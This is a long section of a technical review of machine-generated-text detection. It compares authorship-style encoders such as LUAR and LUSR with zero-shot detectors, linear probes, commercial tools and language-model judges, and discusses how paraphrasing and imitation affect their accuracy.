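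*BBN-U.Oregon's ALERT system at GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Kandula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from BBN and the University of Oregon combined two authorship encoders for a shared task on detection across domains. In 2026, Sung and colleagues, also at BBN, cited that system and the 2024 paper as showing that style features learned from human authors transfer to machine text.

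### Why the transfer might work

The usual explanation is that people write in more varied ways than language models do. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue in the LUSR paper that machine texts therefore cluster in the encoder's space while human texts spread out. Because the cluster is tight, a handful of support texts is enough to locate its centre, and other texts from the model fall near it. Most human texts are farther away, but a low false-alarm rate depends on the few people who write most like the model.

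Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, compared human writing with that of 11 language models in eight kinds of writing. Human texts varied more on a set of linguistic features, including emotional content and the distance between grammatically linked words. Using style embeddings as well, they found that the outputs of newer models vary by similar amounts, which they interpret as a sign that machine text is becoming more uniform.

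Sawant measured the clustering directly with LUAR. He had the model Qwen 3 write blog posts on subjects taken from 50 real bloggers, usually with instructions to copy the blogger's style. The table gives the average similarity between groups of five posts.

| Comparison | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 and Qwen 3, same blogger as target | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 and Qwen 3, different bloggers as targets | 0.86 |
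| One blogger's posts with each other | 0.76 |
| Two different bloggers | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 and real bloggers | 0.52 |

Qwen's posts for different bloggers were more alike than one person's own posts, and any two people's posts were more alike than a person's and the model's. In a smaller run with GLM-4, a model from a different company, texts by the two models had a LUAR similarity of 0.75, about the same as two samples from one blogger.

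Part of this gap may come from the set-up. The models were asked for a short post of two or three paragraphs, while the bloggers, posting between 1999 and 2004, wrote whatever they liked, including lists of links and copied poems. Sawant acknowledges the problem but argues that LUAR must be measuring authorship, since it can tell which blogger a machine post was meant to imitate. That shows that LUAR picks up differences among the machine posts, but format could still explain much of the distance between machine posts and human ones.

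Encoders can also give dissimilar embeddings to texts by the same person. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) used several encoders, including LUAR, CISR and STAR, to compare two reviews by each of 2,114 people. Some pairs by one person were as dissimilar as pairs by different people. A few support texts may therefore represent the style of a language model better than they would represent the styles of many people in the encoder's training data.

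Training on human authors also determines which features of style the encoder captures. To tell authors apart, it has to capture whatever varies between them, such as punctuation, sentence openings and the choice between common synonyms. A language model's text has these features too, so the encoder can place it on the same scales. If models differed from people mainly in a feature that hardly varies among people, contrastive training would not have pushed the encoder to represent it. The encoder transfers to detection to the extent that machine habits are exaggerated human habits or unusual combinations of them, which would explain why the transfer is so uneven across kinds of writing.

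### Is each model a separate author?

The simplest version of the hypothesis is that each model has its own style, and Rivera Soto and colleagues found some support for it. In a two-dimensional map of Reddit texts, LUAR's vectors separated the models from each other and from people much better than SBERT's did. *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts* (2026) found a similar pattern in French fiction without using a neural encoder. Five models wrote new stories from summaries of twentieth-century ones, and weighted counts of the most frequent words grouped the stories fairly well by model, with the human originals in a group of their own. The machine stories also kept part of the grouping of their human sources, so the original author still affected the result. Similarly, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports that embeddings of rewritten literary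 texts showed both the original author's style and patterns specific to the model.

Versions of the same model are much harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a small neural network had to decide which of two related models had written a text, a task where guessing is right half the time. With stylometric features, it was right 59 to 73 per cent of the time. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 were the hardest pair, and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 were among the easier pairs at 71 per cent. A learned embedding did better, at 62 to 92 per cent.

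Treating each model as a separate author is therefore too strong an assumption, and a family of models may be the better unit. A detector given a support sample from one version should also catch texts from closely related models, which is convenient for a user who only wants to know whether a machine wrote something but a drawback for anyone who needs to name the exact model.

Rivera Soto and colleagues also tested support samples that mix text from different models, as when a moderator knows that some posts are machine-written but not which model wrote them. With one support text, LUAR had a partial AUROC of 0.68 and CISR 0.71. With two texts, usually by different models, the scores rose to 0.76 and 0.78, while SBERT stayed at 0.55. A second text therefore helped even when another model wrote it, which fits Sawant's finding that different models resemble each other. CISR may score higher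 than LUAR here because it encodes each text separately, whereas LUAR was trained on groups of texts by a single author.

### Is authorship training what matters?

SBERT's failure in the 2024 test shows that a representation of meaning is not enough for detection. But the test included no plain masked language model, so it leaves open whether an encoder needs to learn about authors at all. Rivera Soto and colleagues partly answer this question with STEB, which scores encoders on collections of machine and human text without support samples.

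| Model | Training | Score on machine text (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Masked language model | 36.0 |
| StyleDistance | Style | 30.1 |
| LUAR (MUD version) | Authorship | 28.2 |
| LUAR (CRUD version) | Authorship | 25.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | Masked language model | 24.8 |
| Counts of surface and grammatical features | None | 24.1 |
| CISR | Authorship | 22.8 |
| E5-large-v2 | Meaning | 9.5 |
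| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Meaning | 6.3 |

RoBERTa-base, which was not trained on authorship, scores within half a point of one version of LUAR and higher than CISR. Simple counts do nearly as well. Much of the ability to separate machine from human text seems to come from sensitivity to exact wording, and training on authors adds only a little in this test.

DeBERTa-v3 leads because of how it was pretrained. A small language model replaces some words in a text, and DeBERTa learns to spot the replacements, which Rivera Soto and colleagues point out is already a form of machine-text detection. Its lead is therefore not evidence that masked models in general are better, though this doesn't affect RoBERTa's result.

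The scores are also low throughout, even for encoders that are nearly perfect in the few-shot test. In that test, the detector uses a support sample to find the right region of the space, whereas STEB mostly measures whether texts fall into the right groups without such a sample. An encoder can group texts poorly and still rank them well by their distance from a known sample. The 2024 experiments do not include a few-shot comparison of LUAR with an untrained RoBERTa, which would show how much authorship training contributes.

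### Shared subject, length and prompts

High few-shot scores could also have causes unrelated to a model's style, such as the support sample and the machine queries coming from the same kind of writing. In the 2024 test, this alone cannot produce a high score, because the human queries come from that kind of writing too. An encoder that recognised only whether a text was a Wikipedia article would place human and machine articles equally close to the support sample.

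Machine texts of the same kind might resemble each other in content because they keep returning to the same themes. SBERT should then have done well, but it did badly on texts of 128 tokens. On ten texts of 32 tokens, however, its partial AUROC was 0.809, up from 0.716 on the longer ones, so something in the openings of machine texts must be recognisable by meaning alone. In one example from the paper, a ChatGPT abstract begins with the motivation for the research, while the human abstract beside it goes straight to the result. If a model opens most of its abstracts that way, SBERT can detect that pattern, though it is debatable whether the pattern counts as content or style.

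The test does not cover cases where the support sample and the query come from different kinds of writing. Rivera Soto and colleagues assume that the user has examples from the relevant domain. Authorship encoders lose much of their accuracy when a person changes genre, and a language model changes its style at least as readily when someone asks for an e-mail instead of an essay. A teacher would therefore probably need sample essays from similar assignments.

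ProtoNet learned to use text length as a shortcut when its training data allowed it, and this did not help on new material. When Rivera Soto and colleagues trained it on human and machine texts of similar length and subject, it scored 0.844 on Amazon reviews. The score fell to 0.769 when they matched only the subject, and to 0.765 when they matched neither. LUAR could not learn this shortcut because its training used no labels for human and machine text. Differences in length could still affect its vectors at test time, but they are unlikely to be the main explanation for its performance, since it still scored 0.909 on 32-token texts, which left little room for such differences.

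The influence of prompts is harder to rule out. All of the machine-written Amazon reviews answer the same kind of request, to write a review in the style of a given reviewer. The perfect scores on these reviews may partly reflect how models respond to that request, and a detector with a support sample from it might do worse on reviews prompted differently. For the Reddit texts used in the map and the classifier experiment, Rivera Soto and colleagues varied the instructions by asking models to answer as different characters, but the replies varied less than the instructions. In the paper's examples, ChatGPT comments on disaster relief as a teenager, a concerned citizen, a sceptical optimist, a pragmatic realist and a passionate activist. Four of the five replies name the role, as in "As a pragmatic realist, I understand that". Only the teenager's reply, which begins with "Ugh", sounds much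 like a particular person.

This supports the claim that a model's habits persist when it writes as a different character. It also means that the experiment tested weak disguises, and the few-shot scores exclude these Reddit texts. The published scores are probably too optimistic for cases where the support sample and the tested text come from the same model but different sets of prompts. For example, a teacher might build a support sample by prompting a chatbot with the assignment, which produces its default essay, while a pupil supplies notes, asks for shorter sentences and requests three revisions.

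## Comparison with other detectors

How style encoders compare with other detectors depends on what sample texts the user has. A teacher with five essays by a known chatbot can use a few-shot detector. An editor with one suspicious story and no samples needs a zero-shot detector. A company with hundreds of thousands of labelled texts can train its own classifier. Style encoders do much better in some of these situations than in others, and most studies test only one.

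### With and without a support sample

In the paper introducing LUSR, Rivera Soto and colleagues ran several zero-shot detectors on the same M4 texts and Amazon reviews as their few-shot test. The two strongest, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, use language models' predictions. Fast-DetectGPT measures how much more probable the words of a text are than alternatives the model might have chosen. Binoculars divides how surprising the text is to one model by how surprising a second model's predictions for the same passage are to the first. The division adjusts for subjects on which almost any text would be surprising.

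Binoculars had a partial AUROC of 0.69 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.65, which means they caught on average about 38 and 30 per cent of machine texts at false-alarm rates up to 1 per cent. With one example, LUSR only matched Binoculars, and LUAR did worse than both. With five examples, all the style and authorship encoders tested scored at least 0.84. Part of that lead may come from the amount of text, since the encoders may have scored groups of five texts and Binoculars single ones.

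A trained classifier did badly on M4. Its developers had fine-tuned Longformer, a language model for long inputs, on MAGE, a collection of texts by people and 27 language models. Its partial AUROC was 0.81 on new texts from MAGE but only 0.58 on M4, which means that it caught about 62 per cent of machine texts in MAGE and 16 per cent in M4. More generally, Xia, Stańczak and Roth note in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* that detectors which are accurate on familiar material often struggle with new prompts, model families or domains.

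### Contrastive training on machine text

Contrastive training can also use machine text directly, with language models in the role of authors. DeTeCtive, a detector from 2024, arranges the training texts in levels. For a machine text $a$, it favours this order of similarities:

$$s(a,\text{same model})>s(a,\text{same developer})>s(a,\text{other developers})>s(a,\text{human})$$

DeTeCtive classifies a new text by looking up the most similar texts in a stored, labelled collection. A user can extend it to a new language model by adding some of that model's texts to the collection, with no further training. The added texts work much like a support sample, except that DeTeCtive's encoder has already learned from other machine-generated text.

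Kandula and colleagues' ALERT system combines two authorship encoders. One uses hard positives and hard negatives to cope with changes of genre, and the other captures finer contrasts in meaning, vocabulary and authorship. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on RAID, a large benchmark for detectors, ALERT caught 91.8 per cent of machine texts and 82.6 per cent of texts altered to evade detection.

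A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is too high for many uses. The publisher in the first section, with 100 machine-written manuscripts among 2,000, would correctly flag 92 of the 100 but also flag 95 manuscripts written by people. ALERT's published abstract gives no detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

### Drawing machine text to a centre

LUSR also has a version that needs no support sample. Rivera Soto and colleagues model only the cluster that machine texts form and treat human writing as whatever lies outside it. This is a one-class detector. It uses a loss called Deep Support Vector Data Description, which pulls every machine text towards a fixed point $c$:

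$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\lVert\phi(f(x_i))-c\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are machine-generated training texts, $f$ is the LUSR encoder and $\phi$ is a small learned network applied to its output. Rivera Soto and colleagues compute $c$ from the machine texts' vectors before this training starts and then keep it fixed. At test time the detector measures a text's distance from $c$ and classifies distant texts as human.

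Squaring the distances gives the outliers the most weight. If three machine texts lie 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 from the centre, their squared distances are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, and the last text accounts for 88 per cent of the loss.

With this loss alone, a network that maps every text, human or machine, to $c$ has a loss of 0 but cannot detect anything. The full objective therefore adds an InfoNCE term with equal weight, using machine texts as one another's positives and human texts as negatives. This term stays high if every text is mapped to $c$, and training can lower it only by moving human texts away from machine texts.

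The detector is zero-shot in that its user needs no examples from the model in question. But it is trained on the 319,071 labelled training texts in MAGE, most of which were also used to train Longformer, so it is closer to a supervised classifier than to Binoculars. The table gives results on MAGE's test texts. The nearest-neighbour detectors use an unchanged encoder and label a text according to the MAGE training texts closest to it.

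| Detector | Partial AUROC | Machine texts caught, on average, at up to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, supervised | 0.81 | 62% |
| LUSR, one-class | 0.78 | 56% |
| Nearest neighbours, LUSR | 0.73 | 46% |
| Nearest neighbours, StyleDistance | 0.66 | 32% |
| Nearest neighbours, LUAR | 0.65 | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.63 | 26% |
| Nearest neighbours, MSR | 0.60 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours, CISR | 0.58 | 16% |
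| Binoculars | 0.54 | 8% |

On MAGE, LUAR and StyleDistance barely beat Fast-DetectGPT, even with hundreds of thousands of labelled texts to search. MAGE mixes ten kinds of writing and 27 models, so there is no single compact region for a detector to find, and each decision rests on one text. The few-shot test is easier because its texts are less varied and each decision uses more than one of them.

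MAGE also has test sets with new models or new kinds of writing. Rivera Soto and colleagues report the full AUROC for these because Longformer's developers had not published the partial AUROC.

| Test | LUSR, one-class | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| New language models | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| New kinds of writing | 0.91 | 0.95 |

On new models, LUSR ranks a human text as more machine-like than a machine text 3 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for Longformer. On new kinds of writing, LUSR makes this error 9 per cent of the time and Longformer 5 per cent. Rivera Soto and colleagues take the first result as a sign that style depends less on the particular model than other features do. One would also expect a style encoder to be weak on new kinds of writing, since a change of genre moves a writer's vectors but $c$ stays fixed at a position set using the old genres.

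The one-class objective alone, rather than style, could explain LUSR's lead on new models, because a new model's text only has to land near the old machine texts to be detected. Training plain RoBERTa-large, LUSR's starting point, with the same objective would separate the two explanations, but the MAGE comparison does not include that version.

### What STEB's scores on machine text measure

The main evidence against style encoders is that DeBERTa-v3-large beats them on machine text in STEB, scoring 36 out of 100 compared with 30 for StyleDistance, 28 for LUAR and 23 for STAR. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute the lead to DeBERTa's pretraining, in which it learned to detect replaced words.

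These scores are V-measures, which are very different from detection rates. They come from 26 datasets of 300 to 2,800 texts each. For each dataset, k-means sorts the vectors into as many groups as there are sources, and the V-measure shows how well the groups match the true sources. Nearly all of the datasets treat each language model as a separate source, so an encoder has to distinguish the models from each other as well as from people. The sets from M4 have five or six sources, and the ten from MAGE have 28.

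Suppose an encoder separated human from machine text perfectly but could not distinguish one model from another. With $m$ models and equal numbers of texts from every source, k-means might put the human texts in one group and an even mixture of all the models in each of the other $m$ groups. Homogeneity and completeness are then equal, and

$$V=1-\frac{m}{m+1}\cdot\frac{\log m}{\log(m+1)}.$$

A perfect detector could get a V-measure of only 25 out of 100 with five language models, and only 5 with MAGE's 27. V-measure is also not adjusted for chance, and randomly sorting 1,680 texts from 28 sources into 28 groups already scores about 7. The encoders' scores of 36, 30, 28 and 23 mostly reflect how well each language model's texts form their own cluster. They are evidence about whether each model has its own style, but little evidence of which encoder would catch more machine text.

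STEB has a separate column for three datasets whose machine texts were altered by paraphrasing, small perturbations or special prompts. These datasets have only two sources, human and machine, so the column is closer to a test of detection. But each dataset has only 400 texts.

| Encoder | 26 sets, mostly one source per model | 3 altered sets, human or machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 36.0 | 100.0 |
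| StyleDistance | 30.1 | 70.1 |
| LUAR (MUD version) | 28.2 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 24.8 | 8.3 |
| Counts of surface and grammatical features | 24.1 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.1 | 35.3 |
| STAR | 22.8 | 100.0 |
| CISR | 22.8 | 64.3 |
| MSR | 17.4 | 0.1 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (meaning) | 6.3 | 0.04 |

The scores range from 0 to 100 because k-means with two groups finds the broadest split in the vectors. If that split is between human and machine text, the score is near 100. If it is between two subjects or two lengths, the score is near 0, even when the vectors also encode who wrote the text. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret, because the V-measure falls quickly as errors increase. A split that puts 95 per cent of the texts on the right side scores about 71. LUAR's 75 could come from 96 per cent accuracy on all three sets, or from perfect scores on two sets and a poor score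 on the third.

MSR's score of 0.1 and DeBERTa's perfect score therefore don't prove that MSR cannot detect machine text or that DeBERTa would detect altered text elsewhere. A perfect split of all three sets without labels suggests that the human and machine texts differ in some large and simple way, perhaps in format or length.

The column does help show whether training on authors matters. STAR, which started as RoBERTa-large, rose from 35 to 100. CISR and StyleDistance both started as RoBERTa-base, which scored 8, and rose to 64 and 70 respectively. On these three sets, training on authors or style made the difference between human and machine writing more prominent. On the 26 other sets, STAR and CISR score no higher than the models they started from.

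### Linear probes on a language model

A detector can also use what a general language model computes while it reads a text. In *RepreGuard*, Chen, Wu and colleagues propose that these internal representations hold fuller information about machine text than the features of earlier detectors. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, reduce the idea to its simplest form. They run a text through Llama-3-8B and keep the vector for the last token at every layer. They compress each vector from 4,096 numbers to 100 and train a logistic regression per layer to separate human from machine text. The weights of each regression, scaled to length 1, give a direction $v^{(\ell)}$, and the score of a text is the average over the $L$ layers of its vector's projection on that direction:

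$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}h^{(\ell)}(x)\cdot v^{(\ell)}$$

A few-shot style detector compares a text with a single direction, as a linear probe does, but its direction is the average embedding of the support texts. That average reflects everything the support texts have in common, including features of their genre that also appear in human texts. The probe also learns from human texts, so its direction can leave out what human and machine-generated texts have in common.

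Quaremba and colleagues compared the probes with 16 detectors on four benchmarks. They trained on one subset of a benchmark, such as Yelp reviews, and tested on another, such as news. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four test subsets of each benchmark. Binoculars needs no training, so its scores are ordinary scores on the same subsets.

| Detector | New kind of text | New language | New generator | New writing task |
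|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa, fully fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| RepreGuard | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Binoculars | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

The probes perform best in every column. Binoculars beats the fine-tuned RoBERTa on new kinds of text but performs close to chance on the writing tasks, which include extending a person's paragraph and restyling a short text.

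The probes came close to their best results with 10 to 100 labelled texts, while RoBERTa needed many more. In that experiment, Quaremba and colleagues used the whole training set, without its labels, to find the 100 compressed dimensions, but the results were nearly the same without compression. The probes therefore suit a user who has a few dozen examples and access to an open model, a situation close to that of a teacher with a support sample.

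One explanation for why linear probes on Llama's layers can detect machine text is that machine texts occupy a narrower region with fewer dimensions than human texts do, so a flat boundary is enough to separate them. Probes with more flexible boundaries did worse. The explanation matches the usual account of why style encoders work.

The results also show that a clustering score is a poor measure of the information in a set of vectors. In STEB, language models similar to Llama score between 8 and 13 on machine text, near the bottom. These are different models, and STEB uses only their last layer, but much of the contrast with the probe's results must come from the method. K-means splits the vectors wherever they differ most, whatever the cause, while the probe is trained to separate human from machine text.

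The study compares probes with 16 other detectors, none of which is a style encoder, and measures performance by the full AUROC. It therefore does not show whether probes would beat LUSR with five examples at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. LUSR and the probes both beat Binoculars, but on different texts and measures.

### Commercial detectors

In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested trained detectors sold by Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on blogging, fiction and scientific writing. The human passages came from archived pages and papers older than ChatGPT. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one passage after reading five of the author's passages, and another from a plain prompt. Both were on the same topic, to separate the effect of imitation from that of subject matter.

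The detectors missed few plainly prompted texts but more of the imitations. According to The Decoder, a news site, they missed an average of 38 of 297 imitations, or 13 per cent. Pangram missed 10 per cent, GPTZero 11 per cent and Originality.ai 18 per cent.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which Pangram 4.1 caught 97 per cent of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. Its true false-alarm rate on similar material is therefore probably below 0.03 per cent. One co-author works at Pangram Labs, though the main finding, that general-purpose models now match the product, hardly favours the company.

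For the publisher with 2,000 manuscripts, such a detector would find 97 of the 100 machine-written ones and probably flag none of the others. No published style encoder performs nearly as well on single texts. The comparison is indirect, however, because the tests used texts of different lengths, and longer texts give any detector more evidence. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection average 751 words, while the few-shot tests of style encoders used texts of at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

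### Asking a language model directly

For years, asking a chatbot whether a machine had written a text worked badly, but Desai and colleagues show how fast this has changed. They gave 72 models the same prompt and one document at a time, with no reference texts. The models had to give observations with quotations, then judge separately who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose was 55 per cent for GPT-4o (2024), 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026).

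On the full collection of 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon equalled Pangram, catching 97 per cent of machine texts and flagging one of the 9,687 human ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as accurate and cost 27 dollars per 1,000 documents, compared with 376 dollars for Pangram. Open-weight models were less accurate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misclassified about 14 per cent of the human texts in the sample as machine-written.

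Since the datasets are public, the models might have seen them in training. Desai and colleagues tested for this with texts newer than the models' training data. Accuracy on 200 new stories was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 new news articles, the models agreed with Pangram 93 to 98 per cent of the time. Of the articles that Pangram labelled human-written, the models labelled 0.5 to 5 per cent machine-written, and nobody knows which labels were correct. The models might also have relied on dates from before 2022 in the texts. However, changing every year in 190 texts to 2026 altered at most four of the 190 verdicts on either question for three leading models, no more than changed when the same question was asked twice.

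These models use much more than style. In one test case, a person had retold a machine's story about a lantern and a firefly in their own words. Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a machine because of the stock plot and the moral at the end, and the prose to a person because of the ungrammatical "mistook greatness with size". A style encoder, by contrast, is supposed to ignore the plot. Machine prose built on a person's ideas, including human text that a model lightly edited, remains the hardest case. Even Fable 5.2 labelled such prose correctly only 81 per cent of the time.

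Desai and colleagues also tested attribution to specific models, using stories, news and opinion pieces by 34 models. Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8 per cent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35 per cent of texts from the other eight companies. It identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. This supports the earlier conclusion that a family of models is a better unit of authorship than a single version.

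The three strongest judges attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues connect this with Anthropic's reports that both companies trained models on Claude's output, which could pass on its style. Training on a rival's output would break the assumption behind DeTeCtive's ordering that a model writes most like others from the same developer.

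### Why LUAR beat GPT-5.2 at finding authors

In STEB's small retrieval test, LUAR ranked the right author first in 83 per cent of searches and among the top eight in 95 per cent, compared with 59 and 69 per cent for GPT-5.2. These results don't necessarily conflict with the strong results of language models as judges, because the tasks have little in common.

Rivera Soto and colleagues made two collections of 16 sentences from each of 100 Amazon reviewers. In a single prompt, they gave GPT-5.2 one collection as a query along with 100 candidate collections, and asked it to rank the candidates by how closely their style matched the query, disregarding topic. Unlike a chatbot, LUAR was trained for this kind of comparison between strangers' writing. Deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a choice between only two sources, and a chatbot has seen enormous amounts of writing by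 both.

A newer model might also narrow the gap in retrieval, since GPT-5.2 did far worse than current models in Desai and colleagues' detection test.

Current models can also name some human authors, though by a different method. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 one anonymous text at a time, without a list of possible authors. It named the reviewer in 55 per cent of 15,136 reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor who wrote them had ever been public. It also gave the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. Accuracy rose with how much the person had published, from 2 per cent for Reddit users with no posts in the forum over the past year to 69 per cent for those with more than 500. When Fable 5.2 was given the public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55 to 76 per cent.

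The language model compares a text with what it learned about known writers in training, so it needs no samples but does badly with writers who rarely appear in its training data. LUAR needs samples of each candidate's writing, but it works just as well for someone who has never published anything else.

LUAR also scales better than prompting a language model. One common Reddit test has 120,000 authors with 16 texts each. Putting them all in a prompt would take about 5.1 million tokens per search, but GPT-5.2 accepts only 400,000. An encoder turns each author's texts into a vector once, and each search then only compares vectors. An encoder could also choose a shortlist for a language model to compare, as in Agarwal and colleagues' search system.

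## Paraphrased and imitative machine text

Rewording and imitation both test whether encoders recognise machine text by its style. Rewording should hurt a detector that relies on style but have little effect on one that relies on subject matter. Imitation goes further by aiming to replace the model's own style with that of a particular person. If a model could write exactly as that person does, its texts and the person's would have the same distribution in the encoder's space, and the encoder could not tell them apart.

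### Rewording

In their 2024 few-shot experiments, Rivera Soto and colleagues gave the detector a support sample from one language model and used a separate model to paraphrase part of the machine-written queries, leaving the human queries unchanged. They repeated the test for the LUSR paper. Both tests used a mild paraphrasing setting, so the results apply to light rewording, not complete rewrites.

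Every encoder scored lower as the share of paraphrased queries rose, though LUSR stayed ahead of LUAR throughout. The detector recovered much of the loss when it had a second support sample containing paraphrased outputs, which it treated like a sample from another model. With both samples, LUSR's partial AUROC stayed above 0.90 even when most of the queries were paraphrased. This means it still caught at least 80 per cent of the machine texts on average at false-alarm rates up to 1 per cent.

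Some of those machine texts were in their original wording, which raises the average. The human queries alone determine the threshold for each false-alarm rate, so the overall score is a weighted average. If a share $r$ of the machine queries is reworded,

$$A(r)=(1-r)\,A_{\text{original}}+r\,A_{\text{reworded}}.$$

If $r$ is 0.8 and the overall score is 0.90, a detector that is perfect on the original texts would still need to score 0.875 on the reworded ones, which means catching 75 per cent of them. The original texts alone therefore cannot account for the overall score.

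The recovery suggests that paraphrasing moved the machine texts to another part of the encoder's space, where they still lay close together, rather than scattering them among the human texts. A likely reason is that the paraphraser is a language model with its own style. This would also explain why paraphrasing had a much larger effect in the 2023 experiments on LUAR, where it lowered the encoder's retrieval score on Reddit and Amazon by about 90 per cent. In those experiments the paraphraser replaced a person's style with a machine's, whereas in the detection tests the style it replaced was already a machine's.

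The published scores hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so they already account for the extra accidental matches that a second support sample brings. Rivera Soto and colleagues used the same paraphraser for the support sample and the tested text, so the scores don't measure detection when the two paraphrasers differ. A teacher would rarely know which tool a pupil had used.

The 2024 paper also compares the style-based detector with a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's operator adds by favouring certain words. On Amazon reviews written by Llama-2, the style-based detector did at least as well as the watermark test once it had 48 tokens of text, and rewording the text affected it less.

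### When detectors point the wrong way

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, tested detectors on imitations of particular writers. Their benchmark, StyloBench, has a literary part and a blog part. For the literary part, they trained three open models further on the work of each of seven authors (Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Fyodor Dostoyevsky, Plato, Bernard Shaw, Jonathan Swift and Mark Twain) and had each model continue 1,000 passages per author, which gave 21,000 imitations. For the blog part, four larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, continued 1,000 posts after reading one to three other posts by the same blogger.

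Gao and colleagues ran seven detectors on these texts and on ordinary machine text from M4. All seven use the word probabilities that an older language model, GPT-J, assigns to a text. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the generating models.

| Detector | What it measures | M4 | Blog imitations | Literary imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Probability compared with alternative wordings | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
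| Log-likelihood | Average probability of the words | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| LogRank | Position of each word among GPT-J's guesses | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| DetectLRR | Ratio of the two measures above | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Lastde++ | Variation in probability, compared with resampled texts | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Lastde | Variation in probability along the text | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Entropy | GPT-J's uncertainty about the next word | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

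An AUROC of 0.20 is worse than guessing. In 80 per cent of pairs, Fast-DetectGPT rated the real author's passage as more machine-like than the imitation. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.80, but only a user who already knew that the text was an imitation would know to reverse them.

Gao and colleagues found an AUROC below 0.5 in 93 of 147 tests on literary texts, compared with 25 of 140 on M4. The entropy detector, which treats high uncertainty as a sign of machine writing and is usually wrong on ordinary text, accounts for 15 of the 25 results below 0.5 on M4 but only 3 of the 93 on the literary texts. The other six detectors scored below 0.5 in 8 per cent of their M4 tests and 71 per cent of their literary ones.

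Gao and colleagues attribute the inversion to differences in text diversity. Most of these detectors rely on people writing more varied and less predictable text than machines do. In a small sample of news texts and their machine continuations, the word vectors of human texts spread over about 10.0 dimensions and those of machine texts over 6.6. For passages by Austen and imitations of her, the figures were 12.0 and 13.1, so the imitations were more varied.

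They also looked for the feature that reverses most strongly. Let $v_G$ be the difference between a machine text's vector and a human text's vector in ordinary writing, and $v_S$ the same difference for imitations, with the vectors taken from inside GPT-2. They looked for the direction $w$, of length 1, that minimises

$$\sum (w\cdot v_G)(w\cdot v_S).$$

The product is negative when the difference changes sign. For example, if $v_G=(1,1)$ and $v_S=(1,-1)$, the first number distinguishes machine text in the same way in both settings, so the direction (1, 0) gives a product of 1. The second number changes sign, so the direction (0, 1) gives −1, the lowest possible value.

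A search like this will find some reversal in almost any two collections, so the important evidence is how well the direction predicts the detectors' behavior. Across 45 sets of texts, the gap between human and machine text along $w$ had a rank correlation stronger than 0.77 with the performance of six of the seven detectors. The detectors also separated meaningless, shuffled texts that differed along $w$, but not those that differed along a perpendicular direction.

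GPT-J's familiarity with the human passages may also contribute to the inversion. Its training data included out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, the source of those passages, so the originals may be unusually easy for it to predict. The scores by author fit this explanation: the log-likelihood detector scored between 0.02 and 0.09 on Austen, whose novels are widely reprinted and quoted, and between 0.12 and 0.53 on Dostoyevsky in translation. On the blogs, which are much less likely to be familiar to GPT-J, the same six detectors inverted only for GPT-4o.

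Gao and colleagues tested no encoder trained on human authors, so StyloBench does not show whether style representations invert too. The nearest system they tried, DeTeCtive, learned contrastively from machine text and was close to chance on the blogs. Its average on the literary texts is 0.54 in the summary and 0.69 in the detailed results, neither of which is an inversion. A RoBERTa classifier trained on M4 scored 0.53 on the literary texts, but after training on literary imitations it scored almost 1.00 on new passages by the same authors and models. The imitations therefore differ from the originals, though the classifier trained on them transferred poorly to the blogs, where it scored 0.68.

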